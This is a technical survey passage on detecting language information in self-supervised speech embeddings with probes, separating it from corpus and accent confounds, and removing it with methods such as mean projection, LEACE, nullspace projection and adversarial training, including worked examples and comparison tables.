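3. Among the recordings nearest to the boundary of the best language-only probe, the other features also separate the languages linearly.

If the embeddings are also centred on zero, a max-margin probe trained on all the features gives some weight to $\mathbf z_m$, even though those features can't improve its already perfect accuracy.

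The proof tilts the language-only probe slightly. Let $\mathbf w$ be that probe's weights, scaled so that $y\,\mathbf w\cdot\mathbf z_p=1$ for the nearest recordings, where $y$ is +1 for one language and −1 for the other. Let $\boldsymbol\epsilon$ be a direction of length 1 in the other features that separates those same recordings. The tilted probe is

$$c_\theta(\mathbf z)=\cos\theta\,(\mathbf w\cdot\mathbf z_p)+\lVert\mathbf w\rVert\sin\theta\,(\boldsymbol\epsilon\cdot\mathbf z_m).$$

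The tilted probe's weights have the same length as the original's, so its scores translate into distances in the same way. For the nearest recordings, $y\,c_\theta$ equals $\cos\theta+\lVert\mathbf w\rVert\beta\sin\theta$, where $\beta=y\,\boldsymbol\epsilon\cdot\mathbf z_m$ is positive. For a small tilt, the first term falls by only about $\theta^2/2$, while the second increases by about $\lVert\mathbf w\rVert\beta\theta$, so the total rises above 1. All other recordings started above 1, and a small enough tilt keeps them there. The tilted probe therefore has a larger margin than the original, so training favors it.

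In a two-dimensional example, the first number reflects language and the second reflects the corpus. German recordings are at (1, 0.5) and Spanish ones at (−1, −0.5). A probe that uses only the first number has a margin of 1, while the max-margin probe gives the second number half as much weight as the first and has a margin of 1.12. Adding German recordings at (3, −0.5) and Spanish ones at (−3, 0.5) doesn't change the max-margin probe. The second number has the opposite sign for these recordings, but they lie further from the boundary than the original ones, so they don't affect the margin.

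Deleting the direction that this probe uses moves all the original German and Spanish recordings to the same point, so no probe can tell them apart. But a German recording made on the Spanish equipment, at (1, −0.5), moves to (0.4, −0.8), and a Spanish recording made on the German equipment moves to (−0.4, 0.8). A probe can still recover the language perfectly from these recordings. Kumar and colleagues also prove that repeating such deletions can eventually destroy the other features entirely.

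The lemma shows that the weight on the other features isn't zero, but not that it is large. Real embeddings rarely divide as neatly as the lemma assumes, and most probes are trained with a penalty on the weights. But the penalty also tends to shift weight onto the other features, because two moderate weights on correlated features add less to the penalty than one large weight.

### When an accent looks like another language

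Even with identical equipment, a probe can mistake an accent for a language. In *Mitigating Accent-Language Confusion in Self-Supervised Speech Representations for Language Identification*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested versions of MMS-LID, a family of language identification systems, on English from non-native speakers. The largest version labelled 93% of clips as English in one corpus, 57% in another, and only 14% in Svarah, a corpus of Indian-accented English. Most of the wrong labels were the speaker's first language or a language related to it or in contact with it.

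To find out why, they trained a linear classifier to separate native English from native speech in the speakers' first languages, without using any accented English. Along the direction $\hat{\mathbf u}$ that this classifier found, accented English lay between the two native groups. They then deleted that direction from each embedding,

$$\mathbf x'=\mathbf x-(\hat{\mathbf u}\cdot\mathbf x)\,\hat{\mathbf u},$$

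and gave the result to the unchanged language classifier. The share of Svarah clips labelled as English rose by 51 to 71 percentage points, depending on the version of the system. Deleting any of 20 random directions brought no improvement.

A direction fitted to separate languages can also separate accents, and deleting it changes both. A removal method fitted to native speakers may alter the embeddings of people with strong accents in ways that would not show up in a test on native speakers. Deleting the direction left the system's answers for native speech almost unchanged, so it hadn't removed all the information about language.

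The native speech in this experiment came from one corpus, FLEURS, and the accented speech from three others, so differences in recording may explain part of the accented speech's in-between position. Kim and colleagues found larger gains for groups whose speech Whisper transcribed with less confidence ($r=0.77$). They treat low confidence as a sign of a stronger accent, but background noise could also lower it.

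### Probing the silence

Pauses in a recording contain the hum of the room and the microphone but hardly any language. If a probe can identify the language from the pauses alone, it is almost certainly detecting the corpus. This test needs no new data. Researchers must cut the pauses out of the waveform and join them together before running the speech model. Selecting the silent frames from the model's output would not work, because the transformer layers have already mixed in information from the surrounding speech.

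This test has exposed serious problems in clinical data. In *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0 on the Pitt corpus, a standard dataset for dementia research. The model detected Alzheimer's disease with 97.2% accuracy from the full recordings and 98.9% from the silences. In a Mandarin corpus, accuracy was 81% from the full recordings and 57.3% from the silences, so silence was of little use there. After noise reduction and volume adjustment, accuracy on the Pitt silences fell to 63.1%.

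Jouaiti and Ma, also using wav2vec 2.0 embeddings, found mixed results in other corpora. In TORGO, a corpus of people with and without a motor speech disorder, silence gave an F1 of 0.90 and the full recordings 0.87. In a Spanish Parkinson's corpus whose makers report recording everyone with the same equipment and under the same conditions, silence gave 0.65 and the full recordings 0.75. Both studies were about predicting illness, but the procedure is the same for language.

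A probe that scores at chance on silence may still be detecting the corpus, because a microphone also changes the sound of the speech. Noise reduction makes the silence test less reliable by cleaning the pauses more thoroughly than the words. In the recordings of people who stutter, it lowered the F1 for predicting the recording site from 0.89 to 0.66 on silence, but left it unchanged on the full recordings. The test therefore works best on recordings without noise reduction. Someone should also listen to the extracted pauses, since they can contain the faint voice of an interviewer, who would usually be speaking the same language.

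### Holding out a corpus

If each language has at least two corpora, researchers can train the probe on one corpus per language and test it on the others. High accuracy is then good evidence that the probe detects language, unless a language's training and test corpora share some other trait. For example, both German corpora might consist of telephone calls.

Performance can fall close to chance when a system is tested on a different corpus. Dey, Saha and Sahidullah (2021), in *Cross-Corpora Language Recognition*, trained systems to identify five Indian languages that appear in each of three corpora. One system had an average equal error rate of 11.8% on new speakers from the corpus it was trained on, but 43.3% and 45.5% on the other two, where guessing gives 50%. The researchers had removed the silences beforehand, so the dependence on the corpus came from the speech segments.

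Part of the problem was the recording equipment. Subtracting each recording's average from its acoustic features, which cancels any constant effect of the microphone, lowered the error on one of the unfamiliar corpora from 46% to 30% for three-second clips. On the other unfamiliar corpus, the error stayed at 43%. That corpus contains telephone conversations in local dialects, so the speech differed as well as the equipment. These were small networks without self-supervised pretraining, but the problem persists in newer systems. *NADI 2026* (2026), a report on a shared task in Arabic speech processing, still lists performance across domains as a consistent problem in language identification.

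A probe that detects language can still lose accuracy on a new corpus, because unfamiliar acoustics can obscure the language cues it uses. Derrida, Duroselle and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Acoustic domain shift in spoken language identification* by fine-tuning a wav2vec 2.0 model on clean speech in French, Spanish, German and Mandarin, then altering the sound of the test recordings.

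| Test recordings | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Clean | 95.3% |
| Distorted by clipping | 92.1% |
| With background conversation | 84.8% |
| With wind noise | 73.6% |

Guessing would give 25%, so the system was still recognising languages in the wind. A probe that loses 20 points on a held-out corpus may therefore still be detecting language, while a fall to chance is much more worrying. Derrida and colleagues also tried two training methods that push embeddings to be similar across recording conditions. Averaged over the four kinds of recording, these scored 85.8% and 86.4%, compared with 85.8% for ordinary training on the same varied data, so such methods can't replace suitable corpora.

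If the original probe fails on a held-out corpus that contains both languages, training a second probe within that corpus can help explain why. If the second probe succeeds on new speakers, the embeddings do encode language in that corpus, and the original probe had learned something that didn't transfer.

Some collections are mixed but unbalanced, with mostly German in one corpus and mostly Spanish in another. A score that Kumar and colleagues devised for text models can then show how much a probe relies on the usual pairing:

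$$\psi=\left|1-\frac{\text{Acc}(S_{\min})}{\text{Acc}^{*}(S_{\min})}\right|.$$

Here $S_{\min}$ contains the recordings that break the pattern, such as Spanish from the mostly German corpus. $\text{Acc}$ is the accuracy of the probe under test, and $\text{Acc}^{*}$ is the accuracy of a probe trained within a single corpus, where differences between corpora can't help it identify the language. If $\text{Acc}$ is 60% and $\text{Acc}^{*}$ is 90%, $\psi$ is 0.33. A score near zero means that the probe does about as well on these recordings as one that couldn't learn to rely on the corpus.

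### Recording the same people in both languages

The cleanest test uses bilingual speakers. If each person speaks both languages in one session, with the same microphone and the same kind of task, a probe cannot infer the language from the voice or the room. In the simple model above, subtracting a person's average embedding in one language from their average in the other cancels the corpus part and anything constant about the voice. A probe trained on some bilinguals and tested on others can then succeed only by using something that changes with the language.

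Two studies of Cantonese–English bilinguals confirm that embeddings change with language when the speaker stays the same. Both drew ten speakers from the SpiCE corpus of interviews. Elbanna trained probes to recognise the speakers in one language and tested them in the other. The probes were less accurate than when tested in their training language, especially for the final layers of wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and a similar model, Data2Vec.

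In *Human-like cross-language generalisation in deep neural speaker embeddings and its acoustic foundations*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) compared short phrases using 18 speaker recognition models. On average, two clips of the same person were more similar than clips of two different people by 0.21 in English and 0.19 in Cantonese, but by only 0.16 when one clip was in each language. The two clips in a pair always contained different phrases, so a change of wording alone doesn't explain the smaller difference across languages. Neither study trained a probe to detect language, which would be the more direct test.

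Testing with bilinguals has drawbacks too. Many have an accent in one of their languages, so a probe trained on native speakers may fail on them for the reason Kim and colleagues describe. People may also differ in how their voices change when they switch languages. Buitrago and Hernando found that the shifts had almost no direction in common across their Spanish–Galician bilinguals, so a linear probe might do poorly on new speakers even if each person's embeddings changed consistently.

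With ten speakers, the effective sample size is closer to ten than to the thousands of clips they provide, so researchers should calculate uncertainty by resampling speakers rather than clips.

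## Methods for removing language and what each guarantees

Methods for removing language from embeddings range from a single subtraction to retraining the speech model. The strongest mathematical guarantee any of them offers is that linear probes cannot recover language from the recordings used to fit the method. Some methods need a language label for every recording they edit, including those in the test set, while others need labels only during fitting.

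### Shifting each language's average

The simplest method moves all the embeddings in one language by the same amount. Hernandez and colleagues call this a language shift:

$$\mathbf h'=\mathbf h-\boldsymbol\mu_{\text{src}}+\boldsymbol\mu_{\text{tgt}},$$

where $\boldsymbol\mu_{\text{src}}$ is the average embedding of the recording's own language and $\boldsymbol\mu_{\text{tgt}}$ is the average for the target language, the one in which they want to detect disease. They compute both averages from healthy speakers in the training data, so that the effects of disease don't get mixed into the correction.

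After the shift, the healthy training speakers have the same average embedding in every language. Kim, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *Language Orthogonalization of Self-Supervised Speech Representations for Cross-lingual Parkinson's Detection*, point out that the spread around that average does not change. Adding a constant $\mathbf c$ to every embedding in language $L$ leaves the covariance matrix, which records how each pair of numbers varies together, as it was:

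$$\operatorname{Cov}(\mathbf h+\mathbf c\mid L)=\operatorname{Cov}(\mathbf h\mid L).$$

If German embeddings vary mostly in one direction and Spanish ones in another, they still do so after the shift.

After the shift, the patients' mean embeddings may also still differ between the two languages. Let $\mathbf d_G$ be the mean embedding of German patients minus that of healthy German speakers, and let $\mathbf d_S$ be the same difference in Spanish. The patients' means then differ by $\mathbf d_G-\mathbf d_S$, which is zero only if the disease has the same average effect on the embeddings in both corpora. That is unlikely if, for example, one corpus contains more severe cases.

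The shift also uses the language label of each recording it edits, which can add information. *Oracle LEACE*, a technical note from the AI research group EleutherAI, warns that edits of this kind can increase what nonlinear classifiers extract, even while removing everything a linear classifier could use. Suppose an embedding is a single number, which is +1 for three quarters of German recordings and −1 for the rest, and the reverse for Spanish. Before the edit, no classifier can be right more than 75% of the time. Subtracting each language's average, +0.5 for German and −0.5 for Spanish, leaves German recordings at +0.5 or −1.5 and Spanish ones at −0.5 or +1.5. No value now occurs in both languages, so a classifier that looks up the value is right every time.

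### Subtracting what a language vector predicts

Kim and colleagues wanted a correction that could vary between speakers of the same language. Their method, language orthogonalization, starts from a second vector $\mathbf g$ for each speaker. This vector has 256 numbers and comes from a separate network trained to identify 107 languages. A linear regression predicts the speech embedding from $\mathbf g$, and the method keeps only the part that the regression fails to predict. The regression minimises

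$$\sum_{i}\lVert\mathbf h_i-A\mathbf g_i\rVert^2+\alpha\lVert A\rVert_F^2$$

over the healthy training speakers, where $\lVert A\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of the matrix $A$. The second term makes this a ridge regression, one that penalises large coefficients. Setting the derivative to zero gives the solution directly:

$$A=H^\top G\,(G^\top G+\alpha I)^{-1},\qquad \mathbf h'=\mathbf h-A\mathbf g.$$

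The rows of $H$ and $G$ are the speech embeddings and language vectors of the healthy training speakers. A smaller $\alpha$ removes more.

The language shift is almost a special case. Suppose $\mathbf g$ were only a label, with a 1 in the position of the speaker's language and zeros elsewhere. For language $j$, with $n_j$ speakers, the regression would then predict

$$\frac{n_j}{n_j+\alpha}\,\boldsymbol\mu_j.$$

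With $\alpha=0$ this is the language's average, so the method would subtract it, as the shift does. With 50 speakers and $\alpha=50$ the method would subtract only half of the average, and a linear probe could use the other half. Real language vectors also differ between speakers of the same language, so the method can change the spread of the embeddings as well as their averages.

At $\alpha=0$, the method guarantees only that the residuals of the fitted speakers are orthogonal to the language vectors ($G^\top H'=0$). The residuals have the same average in every language only if the language label is a linear function of the language vector for those speakers. A good language identifier probably comes close to meeting this condition, but the formula doesn't ensure it. When $\alpha$ is positive, even the orthogonality is only approximate.

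The regression can also overfit the healthy speakers. Kim and colleagues used corpora with 416 speakers, roughly half of them healthy. A regression on 256-dimensional language vectors can reproduce about 200 embeddings exactly if the speakers' language vectors are linearly independent. At $\alpha=0$, the setting behind their main results, every fitted speaker's residual could then be zero. ($G^\top G$ has no inverse in that case, so $\alpha=0$ must mean the limit as $\alpha$ approaches zero.) Such residuals would contain no information about language or anything else. Other speakers' residuals would not be zero, so a test on the fitted speakers would not show whether language remains in the others' residuals. A disease detector trained on the residuals could also learn to separate the fitted healthy speakers from everyone else.

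### Deleting directions one classifier at a time

Iterative nullspace projection uses probes to find what to delete. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, developed it for text, but it works on any fixed vectors. For language it runs as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the language. Its weights form a matrix $W_1$ with one row per language.
2. Delete the part of every embedding that lies in the directions spanned by those rows. What is left lies in the nullspace of $W_1$, the set of vectors $\mathbf h$ for which $W_1\mathbf h=0$.
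3. Train a new classifier on the edited embeddings and delete its directions too.
4. Stop when a new classifier does no better than always guessing the most common language.

With two languages the classifier has a single weight vector $\mathbf w$, and each round computes

$$\mathbf h'=\mathbf h-\frac{\mathbf w\cdot\mathbf h}{\lVert\mathbf w\rVert^2}\,\mathbf w.$$

Ravfogel and colleagues prove that the classifiers from different rounds are orthogonal. The edited embeddings no longer vary along the old directions, so using those directions would not improve a new classifier. All the rounds therefore combine into one projection matrix $P$, which researchers can apply to embeddings of new recordings without knowing the language spoken. Multiplying many projections together accumulates rounding errors, so Ravfogel and colleagues recompute $P$ from the full set of directions after each round.

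A single round of iterative nullspace projection guarantees only that one particular classifier becomes useless, and the next one trained may still succeed. After the last round, the evidence of removal is that the latest classifier failed, which might be because it had too little data or too strong a regularization penalty. When Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds to remove gender from word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still reached 85.0%.

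Another version of the method is meant for cases where the property might still be recoverable within a subgroup. In each round, the classifier trains only on examples from one randomly chosen class of the main task. For disease detection, some rounds would use only patients and others only healthy speakers. The patient rounds require recordings of patients in more than one language, including the target language, and some teams have no patient recordings in that language.

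### Making the averages equal

Training a classifier is an indirect way to find the directions that separate languages. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, calculate them from the averages. For two languages, their mean projection uses the formula above with

$$\mathbf w=\boldsymbol\mu_G-\boldsymbol\mu_S .$$

Mean projection removes $\mathbf w$, the entire difference between the averages, so the edited averages are identical. Its direction depends on every recording, whereas a support vector machine's direction depends mainly on the recordings near its boundary. In experiments on gender in word vectors, one mean projection was enough to keep linear classifiers from detecting gender, while nullspace projection needed 10 to 15 projections.

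One projection is enough because linear probes depend on differences between the languages' average embeddings. If every language has the same average embedding, no linear probe can achieve a lower average loss than the best constant guess. This property, called linear guardedness, holds for any loss $\ell(\mathbf s,y)$ that is convex in the probe's scores $\mathbf s$, such as cross-entropy or squared error. If the averages differ, the property fails, because some linear probe can beat the best constant guess on cross-entropy.

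The first half of the proof uses Jensen's inequality, which states that the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average. Let $p_j$ be the share of recordings in language $j$, and let the probe compute scores $W\mathbf h+\mathbf b$. Its average loss satisfies

$$\sum_j p_j\,\mathbb E\big[\ell(W\mathbf h+\mathbf b,\,j)\mid j\big]\;\ge\;\sum_j p_j\,\ell(W\boldsymbol\mu_j+\mathbf b,\,j)\;=\;\sum_j p_j\,\ell(W\boldsymbol\mu+\mathbf b,\,j).$$

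The equality holds because every $\boldsymbol\mu_j$ equals the overall average $\boldsymbol\mu$. The last expression is the loss of a predictor that outputs the scores $W\boldsymbol\mu+\mathbf b$ for every embedding. So for any linear probe, some constant predictor does at least as well.

The other half of the argument starts from the best constant guess under cross-entropy, which gives each language its share $p_j$ as its probability. The derivative of the loss there with respect to the weights for language $j$ is $p_j(\boldsymbol\mu-\boldsymbol\mu_j)$. If any language's average $\boldsymbol\mu_j$ differs from the overall average $\boldsymbol\mu$, this derivative isn't zero, so a small change to the weights lowers the loss.

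The same differences show how many directions a projection has to delete. For $K$ languages there are $K$ vectors $\boldsymbol\mu_j-\boldsymbol\mu$, but

$$\sum_j p_j(\boldsymbol\mu_j-\boldsymbol\mu)=0,$$

so the others determine the last one. The vectors therefore span at most $K-1$ directions. Three languages need at most two of the 1,024 directions in a typical embedding.

### Three languages in two dimensions

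A small example shows the difference between moving the averages and deleting directions. Each of three languages has two recordings, and each embedding has two numbers. Moving the averages subtracts the language's own average from each embedding and adds the overall average, which is (2, 2).

| Language | Recordings | Average | Recordings after the edit | Average after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
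| German | (5, 2), (3, 2) | (4, 2) | (3, 2), (1, 2) | (2, 2) |
| Spanish | (0, 5), (0, 3) | (0, 4) | (2, 3), (2, 1) | (2, 2) |
| Czech | (3, 1), (1, −1) | (2, 0) | (3, 3), (1, 1) | (2, 2) |

Before the edit, a linear probe can identify the language of all six recordings. After it, the three languages have the same average, so logistic regression can do no better than give each language a probability of one third. But the edit doesn't change how each language's recordings are spread around that average. The German ones lie on a horizontal line through (2, 2), the Spanish ones on a vertical line and the Czech ones on a diagonal. A nonlinear probe can use these differences to identify all six correctly.

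On the same data, a projection instead deletes the directions in which the three averages differ from (2, 2). The differences are (2, 0), (−2, 2) and (0, −2), which span both dimensions, so the projection moves all six recordings to the same point and removes everything else along with language. In an embedding of 1,024 numbers, the same projection would delete two directions and leave 1,022 untouched, and language could remain in how the recordings spread along those.

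Sometimes fewer directions are enough. If the Czech average were (2, 3), halfway between the German and Spanish averages, all three would lie on one line, and deleting that line's direction would make them equal.

### Equal averages and accuracy

The theorem is about loss, but Ravfogel and colleagues define guarding by accuracy: no linear classifier can be more accurate than always guessing the most common label. Equal averages don't quite ensure that. In the one-number example, the shift left German recordings at +0.5 or −1.5 and Spanish ones at −0.5 or +1.5. Both averages are zero, yet answering "German" for every positive number is right 75% of the time. Logistic regression won't learn this rule, because the rule's mistakes lie three times as far from the threshold as its correct answers and raise the loss more than the correct answers lower it. A probe trained to maximise accuracy directly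 could find it.

Outliers cause the same problem, as Haghighatkhah and colleagues show. A few extreme recordings can pull a language's average away from most of its recordings, so two languages can have equal averages while most of their recordings remain apart. They propose equalizing the languages' Tukey medians instead of their averages. The Tukey median is a central point chosen so that every plane through it has as many recordings as possible on each side. They prove that any linear classifier must then make at least $n/(d+1)$ mistakes, rounded up, for $n$ recordings of each language and $d$ numbers per embedding. This bound is weak for speech embeddings, since 600 recordings of each language and 1,024 numbers per embedding guarantee only one mistake. The Tukey median is also very slow to compute in high dimensions, and they recommend using the average in practice.

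### Changing the embedding as little as possible

Many edits make the averages equal, and some do more damage than others. Least-squares concept erasure (LEACE) makes them equal with the smallest possible average squared change to the embeddings. Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of all the embeddings taken together. LEACE computes

$$\mathbf h'=\mathbf h-\Sigma^{1/2}\,UU^\top\,\Sigma^{-1/2}(\mathbf h-\boldsymbol\mu).$$

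The formula, read from right to left, first centres the embedding and whitens it, rescaling it so that every direction has variance 1 and no two directions are correlated. The columns of $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the directions in which the whitened language averages differ. $UU^\top$ picks out the part of the embedding in those directions, $\Sigma^{1/2}$ returns that part to the original scale, and the subtraction removes it. The edit maps $\boldsymbol\mu_j-\boldsymbol\mu$ to exactly zero for every language, which is the theorem's condition.

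If two languages differ on average only in the first number of the embedding, mean projection sets that number to a constant, while LEACE replaces it with its best linear prediction from the other numbers. Each of the other numbers has the same average in both languages, so the prediction does too. The prediction also keeps the first number's linear relationship to the others.

LEACE therefore offers the same protection as mean projection with less distortion. An experiment on HuBERT is consistent with this. Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, removed the identity of speech sounds with LEACE and with two simpler methods that also delete the differences between averages. Linear probes trained after the removal scored 29.6% with each method.

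Once LEACE has been fitted, applying it to a new recording requires only the embedding. *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* (2026) contrasts this with subtracting a regression's prediction, which also requires the second vector, from which the prediction is made, for every new recording. The paper also warns that LEACE can delete many more directions when it is given a long language vector instead of a label. With $K$ labels it deletes at most $K-1$ directions, but with a vector of 256 numbers it can delete up to 256. In one of the paper's examples, LEACE reduced the whole embedding to zero because the vector to be erased was as long as the embedding and correlated with it in every direction, though only weakly in some.

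*The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) tried to remove language with LEACE from text embeddings of Swiss court summaries in German and French. The German and French summaries formed separate clusters along the direction in which the embeddings varied most, and they overlapped after LEACE was applied. The overlap alone would be weak evidence that language was removed, but LEACE mathematically guarantees that the German and French summaries used to fit it end up with the same average embedding.

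### Why the guarantee weakens on new recordings

Every formula so far uses averages from a particular set of recordings, and those are only estimates of the averages for new ones. With the language shift, errors in the estimates can create a difference between languages that did not exist before. Suppose language has no effect whatever on an embedding of $d$ independent, normally distributed numbers with a variance of 1. The estimated averages for German and Spanish will still differ by chance, and subtracting them moves the two languages apart. For new recordings, the expected squared distance between the edited averages is

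$$d\left(\frac1{n_G}+\frac1{n_S}\right),$$

where $n_G$ and $n_S$ are the numbers of recordings behind each estimate. With $d=1{,}024$ and equal numbers of recordings, the best possible linear probe on new recordings would have roughly the following accuracy:

| Recordings per language used for the shift | Accuracy of the best linear probe |
|---|---|
| 100 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 76% |
| 10,000 | 59% |

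A real probe would need a great many edited recordings to find such a difference, so tests on small corpora would usually detect less of it. Here too, the number of speakers matters more than the number of recordings. Mean projection and LEACE can't create a difference in this way, because they apply the same formula to every recording regardless of its language. Errors in their averages instead leave part of a real difference in place.

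Naowarat and colleagues tested how well LEACE works on new speakers. They fitted it to five hours of English speech from 40 people, then trained and tested new probes on 40 other people. The probes' accuracy at identifying speech sounds fell from 87.8% to 29.6%, still well above the 7.8% they would have scored by always guessing the most common sound. Five hours of speech contain plenty of frames, so the remaining accuracy was probably due to LEACE being fitted to the particular voices of the first 40 people.

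Classes that were absent from the fit are even harder to remove. In another experiment, the researchers tried to remove speaker identity, again testing on people LEACE had not seen. Even after they fitted LEACE to 1,172 speakers, deleting 100 of HuBERT's 768 directions left new probes with 23.8% accuracy, and deleting 400 left 8.7%, compared with 2.7% for guessing. Accuracy did fall to the level of guessing when they fitted LEACE to the same data they used to train the probes.

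These methods assume that languages behave similarly, since any fit covers only a sample of the world's languages. The limit of $K-1$ directions applies only to the $K$ languages in the fit. For example, an edit fitted to German, Spanish and Czech may not remove the information that identifies Hungarian.

### Training against a language classifier

The methods above edit finished embeddings. Adversarial training instead changes the speech model so that it produces embeddings from which a classifier can't predict the language. The usual technique is a gradient reversal layer between the embedding and a language classifier. The layer passes the embedding through unchanged, but when the training signal travels back from the classifier, it multiplies that signal by $-\lambda$. With $\theta$ for the speech model's parameters, $\phi$ for the classifier's and $\eta$ for the step size, each training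 step is

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\left(\frac{\partial\mathcal L_{\text{spk}}}{\partial\theta}-\lambda\frac{\partial\mathcal L_{\text{lang}}}{\partial\theta}\right),\qquad \phi\leftarrow\phi-\eta\frac{\partial\mathcal L_{\text{lang}}}{\partial\phi}.$$

The classifier learns to name the language, while the speech model learns to recognise speakers and to make the classifier's loss larger.

In theory, adversarial training could remove more language information than any linear method. If the classifier were always the best possible one, its cross-entropy would equal the uncertainty about the language that remains once the embedding is known. The speech model could raise this cross-entropy at most to the uncertainty without the embedding, which is $\ln K$ for $K$ equally common languages. The embedding would then be independent of language, and no classifier could predict language from it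 better than chance. In practice, the classifier is small and imperfect, and training must also preserve speaker identity. Training provides no proof that the embedding has become independent of language, and the classifier may perform at chance only because it is poor.

Results also depend on how training starts. Menta kept $\lambda$ at zero for the first 200 of 1,000 steps and raised it to 0.1 over the next 500, because a strong adversary early on stopped the model from learning to group voices. Li and colleagues first trained the language classifier alone, with the rest of the model frozen, and then trained everything together. They gave the language loss a weight of 0.1, and the reversal layer multiplies its signal by another 0.1, so the signal reaches the speech model at a hundredth of its unweighted strength. They do not report using a probe to test how much language information remained.

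The adversary may also remove features of the voice that merely happen to be associated with a language in the training data. In *Dual-LoRA*, Shangguan, Du and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this by training two sets of small add-on weights for one frozen speech model, one for speakers and one for languages. A single classifier learns to recognise languages from the language embedding, and its reversed signal acts on the speaker embedding. They then trained a probe on the finished speaker embeddings.

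| Training | Language probe accuracy | Equal error rate for speakers |
|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 72.7% | 1.25% |
| Ordinary gradient reversal | 55.0% | 0.96% |
| Shared classifier | 49.0% | 0.91% |

The paper gives no chance level for the probe, but unless one language made up about half of the recordings, much information about language remained after both kinds of adversarial training. Speaker verification still improved, so better performance on the main task is not evidence that language information has been removed.

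Some systems avoid gradient reversal, which can make training unstable. Menon, Gohil and colleagues (2025), in *LASPA*, used two encoders, one producing a speaker embedding and the other a language embedding. Attention layers let the two embeddings interact, and a decoder uses the result to reconstruct the recording's spectrogram, its pattern of frequencies over time. The decoder needs information about the language to do this, but the language encoder can supply it, so the speaker embedding doesn't have to. The training loss is the plain sum of four parts:

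$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{MSE}}+\mathcal L_{\text{AS}}+\mathcal L_{\text{MAPC}}+\mathcal L_{\text{NLL}}.$$

In order, these penalise reconstruction errors, speaker recognition errors, correlation between the two embeddings, and language recognition errors. The language labels came from an automatic language identifier. After training, only the speaker encoder is used.

LASPA improved speaker recognition, its main task. On a test with bilingual speakers, it lowered the equal error rate of a large ResNet (a standard network design for this task) from 5.96% to 2.38%, while gradient reversal lowered it to 3.69%. LASPA reduced language information much less. Language recognition from speaker embeddings was 78.5% accurate with LASPA, compared with 81.2% for ReDimNet, 88.4% and 89.2% for two ResNets and 91.1% for ECAPA, all trained without LASPA. Menon and colleagues applied LASPA to all four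 designs but don't specify which one produced the 78.5%. If it was ReDimNet, the reduction was only 2.7 percentage points.

### The methods compared

| Method | Labels needed | Guarantee | What can remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language shift | Language of every recording, including new ones | Equal averages for the speakers used in the fit | Differences in spread; differences between patients' averages |
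| Language orthogonalization | A language vector for every recording; health labels for the fit | At $\alpha=0$, fitted residuals orthogonal to the language vectors | Anything the language vector doesn't predict linearly; more if $\alpha$ is large |
| Nullspace projection | Language, for the fit only | Each deleted classifier becomes useless | Directions that the last classifier missed; nonlinear information |
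| Mean projection | Language, for the fit only | Equal averages on the fitting data, so no linear probe has a lower loss there than a constant guess | Nonlinear information; differences on new recordings or in new languages |
| LEACE | Language, for the fit only | As for mean projection, with the smallest average squared change | As for mean projection |
| Gradient reversal | Language, during training | None in practice | Anything the classifier failed to detect |
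| LASPA | Language during training, possibly from an automatic identifier | None | Linear and nonlinear information |

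## Measuring again with a retrained probe

After editing the embeddings, researchers can test for language again with a frozen probe or a retrained probe. A frozen probe is the original probe, applied to the edited embeddings with its old weights. A retrained probe is trained from scratch on edited embeddings and tested on edited embeddings from other speakers. If the frozen probe fails, the embeddings may still encode language in a form that the old weights don't detect, so researchers need a retrained probe to support a claim that language was removed.

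### An edit that removes nothing

Suppose one number in the embedding averages +2.5 in German and −2.5 in Spanish, with a standard deviation of 1 in each language, and the two languages are equally common. A probe that labels every positive value as German and every other value as Spanish is right 99.4% of the time.

Adding 100 to that number in every recording changes the averages to 102.5 and 97.5, so the frozen probe labels every recording German and its accuracy falls to 50%. A retrained probe puts its boundary at 100 and is again right 99.4% of the time. Subtracting 100 restores every original embedding exactly, so the edit can't have removed any information.

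Edits that researchers really use can have the same effect. Mean projection, nullspace projection and LEACE all apply one formula, $\mathbf h'=A\mathbf h+\mathbf c$, to every embedding. With two languages, the frozen probe's score on an edited embedding is

$$\mathbf w\cdot(A\mathbf h+\mathbf c)+b=(A^\top\mathbf w)\cdot\mathbf h+(b+\mathbf w\cdot\mathbf c).$$

The right-hand side is the score of a different linear probe on the original embedding, with weights $A^\top\mathbf w$ and a new threshold. Nobody trained that probe to identify language, so its failure shows only that those particular weights are bad at the task.

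Retraining can find weights that suit the edited embeddings. If $A$ has an inverse, the weights $(A^{-1})^\top\mathbf w$ and a suitable threshold exactly reproduce the original probe's predictions on the unedited embeddings. This applies to every edit that shrinks the component along the language directions without reducing it to zero. For example, if an edit removes 90% of that component, a new probe can compensate with weights ten times as large along those directions. A penalty on large weights could prevent this, so researchers should re-standardise the edited embeddings and retune the strength of the penalty.

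If a frozen probe still succeeds on new speakers, that is good evidence that the embeddings still encode language. A frozen probe also shows how an edit will affect a classifier already in use, which is sometimes what researchers want to know.

### Eleven languages in four text models

Punglia and colleagues ran both tests on four text models, using mathematics problems in eleven languages. They estimated the language directions from 7,500 competition problems and their machine translations. They then deleted those directions from the models' internal vectors for 250 other problems, which were professionally translated, and ran the probes on the edited vectors.

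They found the directions in two ways. One used the differences between the languages' average vectors. The other compared the eleven versions of each problem and took the directions along which the versions differed most. As controls, they also deleted random directions and the directions along which the vectors varied most overall, found without language labels.

The probes were logistic regressions, each trained on 200 problems and tested on the other 50, with all eleven versions of a problem on the same side of the split. Before the edit, the probes identified the language correctly every time. With shuffled labels, they scored about 9%, the level expected by chance for eleven languages. The table gives the frozen probe's accuracy after ten directions were deleted from one layer. The last column gives the lowest accuracy of any retrained probe across all the layers, strengths and numbers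 of directions tested.

| Model | Language averages | Versions of each problem | No language labels | Random | Retrained, lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 35.7% | 44.1% | 36.4% | 100% | 99.93% |
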